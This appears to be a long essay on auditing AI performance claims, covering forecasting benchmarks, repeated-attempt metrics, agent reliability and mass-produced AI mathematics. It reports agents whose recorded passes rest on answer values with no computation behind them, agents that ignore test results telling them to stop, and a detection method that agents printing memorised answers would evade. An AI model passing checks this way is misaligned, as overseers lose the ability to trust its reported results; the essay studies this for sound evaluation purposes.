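Noise can fall because errors cancel across many answers, or because a forecaster ignores irrelevant news, which takes some knowledge of how the domain works. Superforecasters probably did some of both, because they could see their teammates' forecasts. If lower noise makes up half of their lead over ordinary people, defenders of averaging can fairly say that it seems inconsistent to dismiss an AI system for beating experts in the same way. But the BIN model gives both kinds of noise reduction the same label, so an auditor has to compare single runs with the ensemble to tell them apart.

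People who split error into bias and variance would rerun the system to see how much of its BIN noise disappears. Whatever remains is a stable response to the wrong things, which is a fault in the system's knowledge even though it counts as noise in the BIN model. Consistency checks can find some of these responses without waiting for outcomes. For example, GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Turtel and colleagues trained, contradicted itself more after a remark about a phone battery.

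The tournament results suggest that noise reduction may be more than a shallow part of skill, at least if skill is judged by tests outside the claimed domain. The questions ranged from bond yields to Arctic sea ice, and few people can have had special knowledge of them all. A habit of discounting weak evidence may carry over to a new subject better than knowledge of an old one does. Researchers who study a model's internals could test for this more directly by tracing which news items change its forecast and checking whether it discounts the same kinds of weak evidence in unfamiliar subjects.

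## A test case: AI systems and superforecasters

Superforecasters have become the usual standard for AI forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with them. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. Even if both results are real, averaging may explain much of them. Cassi's system combines several models and can see a market price that already pools the opinions of many traders.

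### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, uses only questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Every two weeks it has a new round of 500 yes-or-no questions of two types, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?* A program generates 250 dataset questions from public statistics. One is whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year's time. The other 250, the market questions, come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two types count equally towards the overall score.

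The leaderboard reports a Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced in March 2026:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Someone who always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50. A perfect forecaster would score 100.

About forty superforecasters answered ForecastBench questions once, in July 2024, and the benchmark uses the median of their forecasts. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts all scores for question difficulty.

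### How Cassi's system combines models

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) describes Cassi's method. The system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent news and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models (o3 and GPT-5 at the time) then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

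For market questions, a model also reviews any forecast that is far from the market price and may change it. This improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, at a time when the best AI systems trailed the superforecasters by 0.017. Cassi has since refined the system but kept its overall design. The AI company xAI used a simpler method, in which its Grok model searched the web, made eight forecasts and averaged them.

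### What the parity claim says

The institute counts a system as having reached parity if its score is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for xAI's submissions were 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's was 0.14. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) made a similar claim for another system eight months earlier.

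A high p-value means only that the data did not show a difference, possibly because there were too few questions. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with outperformance, and warns that the rankings may change as more questions resolve. It also acknowledges that comparisons with forecasts from 2024 become less reliable over time.

The evidence is broader on dataset questions, where 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. But the institute notes that these questions suit language models, because looking up data and calculating how often something has happened before helps to answer them. Early rankings can also reverse. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but only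 one still did in mid-April.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI systems. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, still makes some reasonable points.

AI systems keep improving, while the human forecasts they compete with date from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment says that an average of about eight people answered each question, half the number it would use for a basic client project.

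But the human score is a group result. A reader of *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark compared a single model with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than the forecasts of individual members. The criticism was fair in 2025, when the leading entry was GPT-4.5 on its own. It matters less for Cassi and xAI, whose systems also combine several forecasts.

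Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. It cites a finding the institute itself published in October 2025. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. This is strong evidence that GPT-4.5 relied on the market price, but it doesn't show how much Cassi's newer system does.

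Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. The system's written explanations cited market-based trackers as a major source. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but one correct forecast is little evidence. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score on that question was 0.0064, compared with 0 for the superforecasters.

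### The score for copying the price

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price. For each market question, ForecastBench includes in the prompt a price from ten days before the deadline, and the superforecasters saw these prices too.

To adjust for difficulty, the benchmark subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. The superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 of their market questions that have resolved, and the price had 0.1003. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173, where a negative number means that they beat the price. The benchmark then adds the price's average Brier score over all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the result to the index:

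100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6.

Anyone who submitted the due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.3. The price in the prompt is older and has a Brier score about 0.0076 worse, so copying it gives an index of 70.9, the copier line.

| Forecasts on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
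| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copy of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models are ordinary language models, which the institute runs without search or other tools. It gives them the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, they hardly did better than answering 50% every time. Including it typically raised their scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored higher by repeating the price unchanged. Nearly all of their skill on market questions therefore came from the traders.

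Cassi's system scored well above the copier line, so it can't have been only copying. Its lead over the superforecasters is much less certain. The system's adjusted score was −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055, and the superforecasters' interval ran from −0.0354 to −0.0016. Each interval implies a standard error of about 0.009, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.012. The lead of 0.0047 is less than half that standard error.

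Dominus is a pseudonym, but some of these figures are easy to check. The formula reproduces the superforecasters' published scores of 80.3 in April and 75.6 in August. Their forecasts did not change in between, but their index fell because the market questions that had resolved by August were harder on average, which raised the number that the benchmark adds back. An auditor who compares index scores from different months could mistake the drop for a loss of skill.

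### Why 527 entries need a correction

Dominus used a bootstrap to test whether each of 527 entries was better or worse than the market price. The test resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, to measure how much its average score varied. Without any correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the price.

Those p-values would be impressive in a single test, but with hundreds of entries, some will appear to beat the price by luck. If all 527 were exactly as accurate as the price, about 13 would still appear to beat it, since a 95% interval lies entirely on the favourable side 2.5% of the time (527 × 0.025 = 13.2). However, 437 entries were clearly worse than the price, which leaves 90 that might have been equal to it. Chance alone would make about two of those 90 appear to beat the price, which matches the number that did.

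Dominus therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. It works as follows:

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at each rank k with 0.05 × k / 527.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is no higher than this limit, and accept the results from rank 1 to rank k.

Among entries that might beat the price, the limit is about 0.0001 at rank 1 and 0.0002 at rank 2. Cassi's 0.004 and the superforecasters' 0.017 both miss by a wide margin. They would miss even if only the 90 plausible entries counted, since the limit at rank 1 would then be 0.0006. In the other direction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price after correction. (This is more than the 437 without correction because the limit at rank 442 is 0.042, which is looser than the original 0.025.)

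Dominus considers it fair to read the two best results without a correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This seems right for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi's system in July because it ranked first on market questions, and the August analysis includes the results that put it there. A proper held-out test would score the system only on questions that resolved after the July announcement.

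Dominus says that the 442 entries did worse than the price they were given, but the test compared them with the newer due-date price. An entry that exactly copied the price in its prompt would have done slightly worse than the due-date price and, with enough questions, could have been among the 442. A simpler comparison, which avoids this problem, is with the copier line of 70.9. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 (75%) scored no higher than that. The due-date price is a reasonable standard for a system that can search the web, because the system could have looked it up.

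### Information beyond the price

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market price and still have useful information that the price lacks. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, looked for such information in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The researchers fitted one formula that predicted outcomes from the price alone and another that also used a model's forecast. They measured how much more probability the second formula gave to what happened.

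Adding a second forecast always improves the fit a little, even if the forecast is random, so the researchers subtracted the improvement that chance would produce. For language models, the remaining gain was 0.0012 on a logarithmic scale, or about 0.1% more probability on the actual outcome. For superforecasters in the 2024 round, it was 0.091, or nearly 10% more. When they scored both groups on the same 56 questions, the models' forecasts made the predictions slightly worse. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to versions of GPT-5, and the newer ones added no more than the older ones.

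In the BIN model's terms, this suggests that most of the language models had little information of their own. The comparison with people is less secure because it covers only one round and appears to use the older price from the prompt. Superforecasters could also read ten more days of news before they answered, while most of the models could not search, so part of the human advantage may be fresher news.

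Most of the forecasts also came from standard models that the institute ran. Systems from outside teams, which search for news and combine models as Cassi's does, had a larger average gain of 0.0040. But most of that gain came from a single round, and without that round it was close to zero. Vaticinus Research also develops forecasting systems, and it declares no other competing interests.

Some AI developers say they regularly beat market prices. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The AI could have done this even if it would do no better than the market price on ForecastBench, because a trader can choose to bet only when the price looks wrong. The result may also be another case of a few winners among many entrants, since founders whose bots lost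 money are less likely to talk about it.

### Bots and professionals on the same questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid Good Judgment's main objections. Wilson (2026) explains in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots at about the same time. The professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hides from the bots. Metaculus chooses the ten bots for the opposing team by their scores on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't influence the choice.

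For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. The bot team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, meaning that it typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. Its score was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, which Wilson reported on 1 December. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the summer one 93.5% of the time.

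Averaging helped the bots most when teams were small. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of the best two to ten bots all scored around −2 and larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

Metaculus added the bots in order of rank, so each larger team contained weaker members. Beyond about ten bots, the lower quality of the added bots outweighed the shrinking benefit of cancelling errors. Ten more bots as good as the first ten might have helped, or at least done no harm, so the result doesn't show that ten is a natural limit for ensembles.

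The bots may also depend more on averaging than the professionals do, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in summer. But the professionals could read each other's forecasts, so their individual scores already include some of the benefit of teamwork. The bots got that benefit only when Metaculus combined their answers.

Individual bots have done better elsewhere. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 Cassi's bot was fourth in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots, and that bots held five of the top ten places around then. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots.

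### Which explanation fits

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI equals or beats the best human forecasters. Until the new results are published, Metaculus's summer tournament is the better guide, because people and bots answered the same questions. Its results are evidence that a team of bots forecasts as well as a team of professionals, but not that the bots are superhuman.

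Aggregated noise explains most of the ordinary language models' performance on market questions. The market averages traders' errors before a model reads the question, so running the model repeatedly would not reveal the averaging. A market price also combines what different traders know, but that isn't the model's own skill either.

Dataset questions have no market price, so AI systems must have matched the superforecasters on them without copying one. A system that finds the right records and works out how often similar changes have happened is applying a general method, which is at least a modest kind of coherent specialisation. We can't tell from the published scores how much of the systems' success came from this method rather than from combining forecasts.

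The evidence doesn't settle whether Cassi's system scored above the copier line because of better research, because several models' errors cancelled, or partly by luck. Cassi compared versions with and without the final check against the market price, but the version without it could still have found prices through its web searches. Nobody seems to have published the accuracy of the system's single runs. An auditor would need that, along with results from a version with no access to market prices.

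Conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash is if a certain party wins an election, would also help. Markets rarely price them, so AI systems have less to copy, and averages of sensible forecasts can break the rule that links conditional and joint probabilities. Alexander reports that when the institute tried such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to believed AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, and expected better measurements within a few months.

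## What does one success in many attempts show?

Cassi and xAI combine several forecasts because nobody knows in advance which one is best. On other tasks, someone can check whether an answer is right, for example by running a program or checking a proof, so the system needs to succeed only once in many attempts. People who count the whole process as the system regard that success as real skill, while those who measure variance also want to know about the failed attempts.

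### Two ways to count repeated attempts

Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names, both of which Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, define. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k succeed. If a system has probability p of succeeding at a task, independently each time, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

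pass^k = pᵏ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds (pass@10) is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the chance that all ten succeed (pass^10) is 0.3¹⁰, or less than one in 100,000. Pass@10 matters to a programmer who can test ten drafts and keep one that works, while pass^10 matters to a company that lets an agent send ten payments unattended.

The gap is this wide only if every task has the same 30% chance. If a system always fails the same tasks, as System A did, its pass@10 and pass^10 both equal its single-run accuracy. The gap between the two measures therefore shows how much results on individual tasks vary from run to run.

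*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) estimates pass^k from n runs of each task. If c runs succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. These estimates are then averaged over the tasks. With seven successes in ten runs and k = 3, the estimate is 35/120, or 29%. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.7 gives 34%. That method overestimates on average, because a lucky count raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

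### Agents that succeed only some of the time

The same researchers tested agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software. An agent built on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%. It therefore solved about 36% of the tasks every time, failed about 22% every time and had mixed results on the other 42%. Its single-run accuracy was 57.6%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass@10 would have been almost 100% and its pass^10 about 0.4%, so its results were far more consistent than that.

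*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mixture on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 87 of the tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time, and its average run passed 19.3% of them. The variance of its scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so about 22% of the variation came from differences between runs of the same task. A minority of tasks accounted for nearly all of this instability.

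Five runs are too few to be sure which tasks are stable. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time will still pass it five times in a row 59% of the time, so some of the 12 may be less stable than they look. When the researchers repeated 50 of the 87 tasks in a second set of runs, 23 moved between pass, partial credit and fail, compared with about 13 expected from the first set.

They also applied the method to Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line, using five runs from each of five newer configurations. The first runs produced 180 passes, but in 68 of those cases the same agent failed the task in at least one later run. For Claude Fable 5.1, this happened in 21 of 43 cases. Someone who saw only the first runs would have counted all 180 passes as equally good evidence of skill.

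Rabanser and colleagues looked for improvement over time. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on a simulation of airline customer service. Their twelve metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and the harm its errors do. For consistency of results, they average

(2p − 1)²

over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. With only five runs per task, though, an agent that succeeded purely at random would average 0.2 instead of 0, so the measure flatters erratic agents a little.

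Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Results stayed inconsistent for every model, even though the researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more in which one they try. Most agents still performed well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions.

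### Why the same task goes differently

Some of the variation between runs isn't random error in the system. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues examined three possible causes. They removed the first, randomness in the model's output, by setting the temperature to 0 and controlling how the hardware grouped its calculations. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. Cosmetic changes to the desktop also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%, so a deterministic agent can still fail because a window looks slightly different.

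Ambiguous instructions mattered more. If a request has two sensible readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that alternates between them will look unreliable. The researchers rewrote the tasks to state what counts as success, which raised the GPT-5 agent's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%. They took the criteria from the grading programs, so the agents may have learned more than a careful user would have told them.

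The remaining cause was that agents chose different plans in different runs. The researchers gave each agent a plan based on what had worked and failed in its earlier runs, and refined the plan once. This raised the GPT-5 agent's pass^3 further, to 65.1%, but did not improve Claude's, which went from 67.3% to 66.2%. An auditor should therefore read some of the failed runs before treating the variation as noise, since a clearer instruction may fix a problem that more attempts would only hide.

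### Hundreds of open problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted what its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes as a broad range of new results from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the 722 manuscripts formed 372 groups, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%.

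A valid proof is valid however many attempts failed before it, because its validity depends only on whether each step follows from the earlier ones. By contrast, a forecaster who tops a leaderboard of hundreds may just have been lucky, and later forecasts may show it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that mathematical results like these function as "an existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics, but that several questions remain.

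Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, makes this kind of checking very reliable. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. But somebody still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted. If the original statement has to hold for every even number but the Lean version only has to hold for at least one, the computer will correctly accept a proof of a much easier statement. By 10 October, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed this match for the new results.

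Human readers have to check results that lack a Lean proof, and they are slower and miss errors. By the same date OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from an independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted, points out that AI can now produce arguments that the person who prompted it can neither understand nor verify. In that case, a paper's author can't be the first to check it, as would normally happen.

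### What a yield of 9% means

Solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems is a yield of roughly 9%, or 6% for full solutions alone. The human baseline on open problems is zero, so these rates are not comparable to low exam scores.

The yield is a poor measure of the model's skill because it depends on which problems were chosen. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a yield of 45%. The later, lower yield doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, since a longer list will probably include harder problems.

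The meaning of the 9% figure also depends on the number of runs. If the model had one run at each problem, 9% is its single-run accuracy. If it had ten runs at each and all the problems were equally hard, 9% is its pass@10, and a single run would succeed only about 1% of the time. The report that most results came from a single prompt favours the first reading, but it covers only the successes, not the other 3,600 or so problems. It also doesn't show whether the model would solve the same 372 again. A second run on those 372 would show whether the model can reliably solve a particular tenth of the list or has a small chance on much of it.

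Blind search probably doesn't explain most of the results. A program can sometimes disprove a conjecture by trying many candidates until it finds a counterexample. But Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, and trying candidates one at a time can't prove a statement about infinitely many cases.

### Does the checker supply the skill?

Defenders of generating many attempts and filtering them say the skill belongs to the whole system. Mathematicians also fill notebooks with failed ideas and publish the one that worked, and the failures don't make the theorem less valuable. On this view, a model that outputs only the proofs Lean accepts is a reliable prover, even if most of its drafts fail.

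The opposing view is that checking the attempts is the hard part. With a perfect checker and unlimited time, a program that typed random symbols would eventually prove every provable theorem. So one success after enough attempts doesn't show that the system producing them has any skill.

This argument holds for unlimited attempts but is weak for any realistic number. There are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 symbols drawn from an alphabet of 50, and hardly any of them prove a given theorem. A model that finds a proof in ten attempts, or even in a million, has done nearly all of the selection itself, though the checker makes the published results trustworthy. Mathematicians also had Lean for years, and it did not solve these problems for them.

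The balance changes when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system publishes the first answer that passes. The share of published answers that are right is

p / (p + f(1 − p)),

where p is single-run accuracy, the same for every task. The table gives this share for a fairly good system and a very weak one.

| Single-run accuracy | No wrong answers accepted | 1% of wrong answers accepted | 20% of wrong answers accepted |
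|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 68% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 5% |

More attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but they don't improve these figures. If a system can't solve a problem at all and makes 100 attempts, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of them. A weak system that makes a great many attempts therefore needs an almost perfect checker, such as Lean. Most graders aren't accurate enough.

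Sediqin and colleagues re-ran the grading programs of Agents' Last Exam on the agents' saved work and found that between two and nine recorded passes per model were failures. For 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 recorded passes, and 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22, they found no computation that could have produced the answer. In most of these cases, the agent had written down a value that matched the answer key without calculating it or reading it anywhere. A grader that checks only the final value would pass them all, though the researchers don't claim that the agents meant to cheat.

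An agent might instead check its own work. To do that, it has to know when it has failed, and Rabanser and colleagues found no clear improvement in this ability on GAIA. It also has to act on what it finds. Peng and colleagues gave 13 models industrial data to analyse, with tests that showed whether the next analysis would be valid. The models chose correctly 92% of the time when the test result meant they could continue, but only 19% when it meant they should stop or change course. In 174 of the wrong decisions, the agent had reported the correct test result before running the analysis that the result ruled out.

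### When nobody can check the answer

Without a checker, users can't obtain the performance that pass@k measures. A system that is right 30% of the time will probably produce a right answer in ten attempts, but a user who can't recognise it and picks one at random will be right only 30% of the time. Voting helps if the right answer is the most common one. Choosing the most convincing answer may not help, since a wrong forecast about 2035 can be as well argued as a right one.

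Actions with lasting effects are similar, because checking them afterwards is too late. Rabanser and colleagues therefore argue that the more independently an agent works, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable on its own. For unattended work, an auditor should give most weight to pass^k, with k set to the number of times the agent will do the job before anyone checks it.

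When a checker picks one success out of many attempts, the result isn't aggregated noise, because the checker discards errors instead of making them cancel. But one proof doesn't establish coherent specialisation either, since the successful attempt may rest on a method the system can't apply to the next problem. Success on closely related problems would be better evidence.

### What an auditor must be told

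An auditor needs the number of attempts on every problem, including the unsolved ones. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, remarked that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. If a company tries ten problems and solves them all, its system's success rate on such problems is probably above 74%, since a lower rate would produce ten successes in ten attempts less than 5% of the time. If it tries 1,000 and publishes the ten it solved, the rate is about 1%. The same ten valid proofs would be published in both cases. OpenAI's October release was much more informative in this respect because it gave a figure of about 4,000 problems.

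The auditor should also know which attempts the developers discarded, and why. Some reasons are legitimate. For example, Sediqin and colleagues excluded runs in which the agent's credit ran out or its test environment crashed, and they applied the same rule to every agent. But a developer who decides to exclude a bad run after seeing its score is choosing the result.

Who selects the successful attempt also matters. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts to present. OpenAI staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a newsletter article, objects that the rules of First Proof forbade this kind of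 human input. Such input doesn't invalidate a correct proof, but an expert who can pick the one sound argument out of five is doing the checking, and a user without that expertise wouldn't get the same results from the model.

For the October release, OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, according to Leech and colleagues. An auditor would want the same for a random sample of the unsolved problems, including how often the model produced a wrong proof. A model that reports failure on 3,600 problems identifies its limits much better than one that claims to have solved all 4,000 and relies on others to find the wrong proofs. Outsiders can't measure this while the model is unreleased, and AGMAI has asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use.

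## An audit step by step

An auditor with a limited budget should start with the cheap tests, because one of them may account for most of the score. Counting runs costs little, whereas examining a network's internals takes expertise and access that few people have. A sensible order is:

1. Fix the claim and the human baseline.
2. Freeze the system.
3. Obtain every run, including the discarded ones.
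4. Measure single-run accuracy and plot accuracy against ensemble size.
5. Compare the score with the simplest baseline, such as copying what the prompt supplies.
6. Repeat the same tasks.
7. Apply consistency checks.
8. Run held-out tests.
9. Examine the internals, if access allows.

### Three systems that score 90%

Suppose three invented systems judge whether two medicines are dangerous to take together. Each scores 90% on the same 500 pairs, half of which are dangerous. Pharmacists average 80%. (A and B here are not the earlier systems that averaged 80%.)

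- A is right on the same 450 pairs every time.
- B takes a majority vote of 25 independent runs. Each run has a 62.5% chance of being right on any pair, which gives the majority a 90% chance.
- C is a single model. Its developers collected B's votes on thousands of other pairs and trained C to reproduce them. It gives the same answer to a pair every time.

C could have outperformed B, because training on many votes can average out their errors, but in this example it also reached 90%.

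| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Single-run accuracy | 90% | 62.5% | 90% |
| Pairs right in all of five single runs | 90% | 9.5% | 90% |
| Pairs right in all of five published answers | 90% | 59% | 90% |
| Contradictions when the medicines swap places | 1% | 18% | 15% |
| Score on new medicines | 86% | 85% | 70% |

The first four rows follow from the descriptions above, and the last two add further invented results.

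### Before the first test

Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down what the system is supposed to do, which cases the claim covers and whom the system is supposed to outperform. "Better than pharmacists at spotting dangerous pairs of common medicines" is specific enough to test, but "superhuman at pharmacology" is so vague that the developers could dismiss any failure as outside what they meant.

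The auditor should also set the human baseline at this stage. Three pharmacists who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, reach 89.6% by majority vote. All three systems would then only match that panel, which would make the claim of superhuman performance much less impressive, though it would not favour either explanation of the score. Testing pharmacists without their usual reference books would make the systems look better than they are.

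Freezing the system means fixing the prompt, the temperature, the tools and the voting rule as well as the model. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, warns that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. She said better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

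Outsiders can't freeze a commercial system, but they can give it the same fifty pairs at the start and end of the audit. If A's answers change, the company has probably updated it. B's answers would change anyway, so an auditor who hadn't yet measured B's variance might mistake noise for an update.

The auditor needs every run of B, which means all 12,500 individual answers behind the 500 votes. Widespread disagreement among those answers is evidence of aggregated noise, and a log that leaves out some runs can hide that disagreement. Choosing one run per task also affects the score, even when the choice is honest. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, whom Sediqin and colleagues cite, found that single-run accuracy on SWE-bench varied by up to six points depending on which run they selected.

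In their own tests of AI agents, Sediqin and colleagues found that a recorded pass tended to overstate how well an agent did over repeated runs, while a recorded failure tended to understate it. On unstable tasks with a recorded pass, the average score over repeated runs was 0.12 to 0.31 lower than the recorded score, depending on the model. The two effects nearly cancelled over all tasks, so the average recorded score was about right, but someone who picked out the recorded passes as examples of skill would have overestimated the agents.

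### Single runs and the simplest baseline

Single-run accuracy immediately shows that B depends on aggregation. A single run is right 62.5% of the time, less often than a pharmacist. A vote of five runs reaches 72.5%, a vote of 15 reaches 84.1%, and accuracy is still rising at the published size of 25. With 101 runs, B would be right more than 99% of the time. Real ensembles level off much sooner because their members share errors.

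A steep curve like B's favours aggregated noise. A flat curve shows only that nothing is averaging answers when the system is used, so it can't distinguish A from C. A flat curve can also mislead if the auditor has set the temperature to 0. Varying the temperature helps detect averaging during training, but C would look steady if its training had made it confident in B's votes.

The auditor next compares the systems with a rule that requires no understanding. In this example, the prompt includes the leaflet for each medicine, and the rule answers "dangerous" whenever one leaflet names the other medicine. The rule scores 58%, so all three systems do much better than copying. If it had scored 89%, nearly all of their apparent skill would have come from the people who wrote the leaflets, just as the score of a forecaster near the copier line comes from the market.

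The auditor can also rerun the test without the leaflets. A fall to 50% would show that the system depends on them, but not that it copies them, since a pharmacist with no other source would also need the leaflets.

Agents leave a record of their actions, so copying can be checked more directly. Sediqin and colleagues search for each value of a correct answer in the output of the agent's commands, the material it read and the text it typed. A value that appears in none of these, or only in the typed text, may not come from any real work. To test the method, they planted correct answers in runs that the method had previously cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 cases where nothing in the run accounted for the value, but only 2 of 45 where the agent's own code wrote it. An agent that writes a short program to print a memorised answer would therefore usually escape detection.

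### Repeating the tasks

Testing each system five times on the same 20 pairs takes only 100 runs per system. On average, A and C would each be right all five times on 18 pairs, while B's single runs would be right all five times on about two (0.625⁵ = 9.5%).

Some companies may sell only the final vote. Repetition still works because the vote itself varies. B's published answer is right 90% of the time on every pair, so it is right five times in a row on only 59% of them (0.9⁵). A and C are again right all five times on 90% of pairs.

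Each run needs a new random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, as in the experiments by Hägele and colleagues. Error-incoherence is 0 for A and C and 0.625 for B's single runs. Answers that vary between runs are evidence of noise, unless the question is ambiguous. Answers that stay the same rule out noise at the time of use, but a system with 450 memorised answers would also give them.

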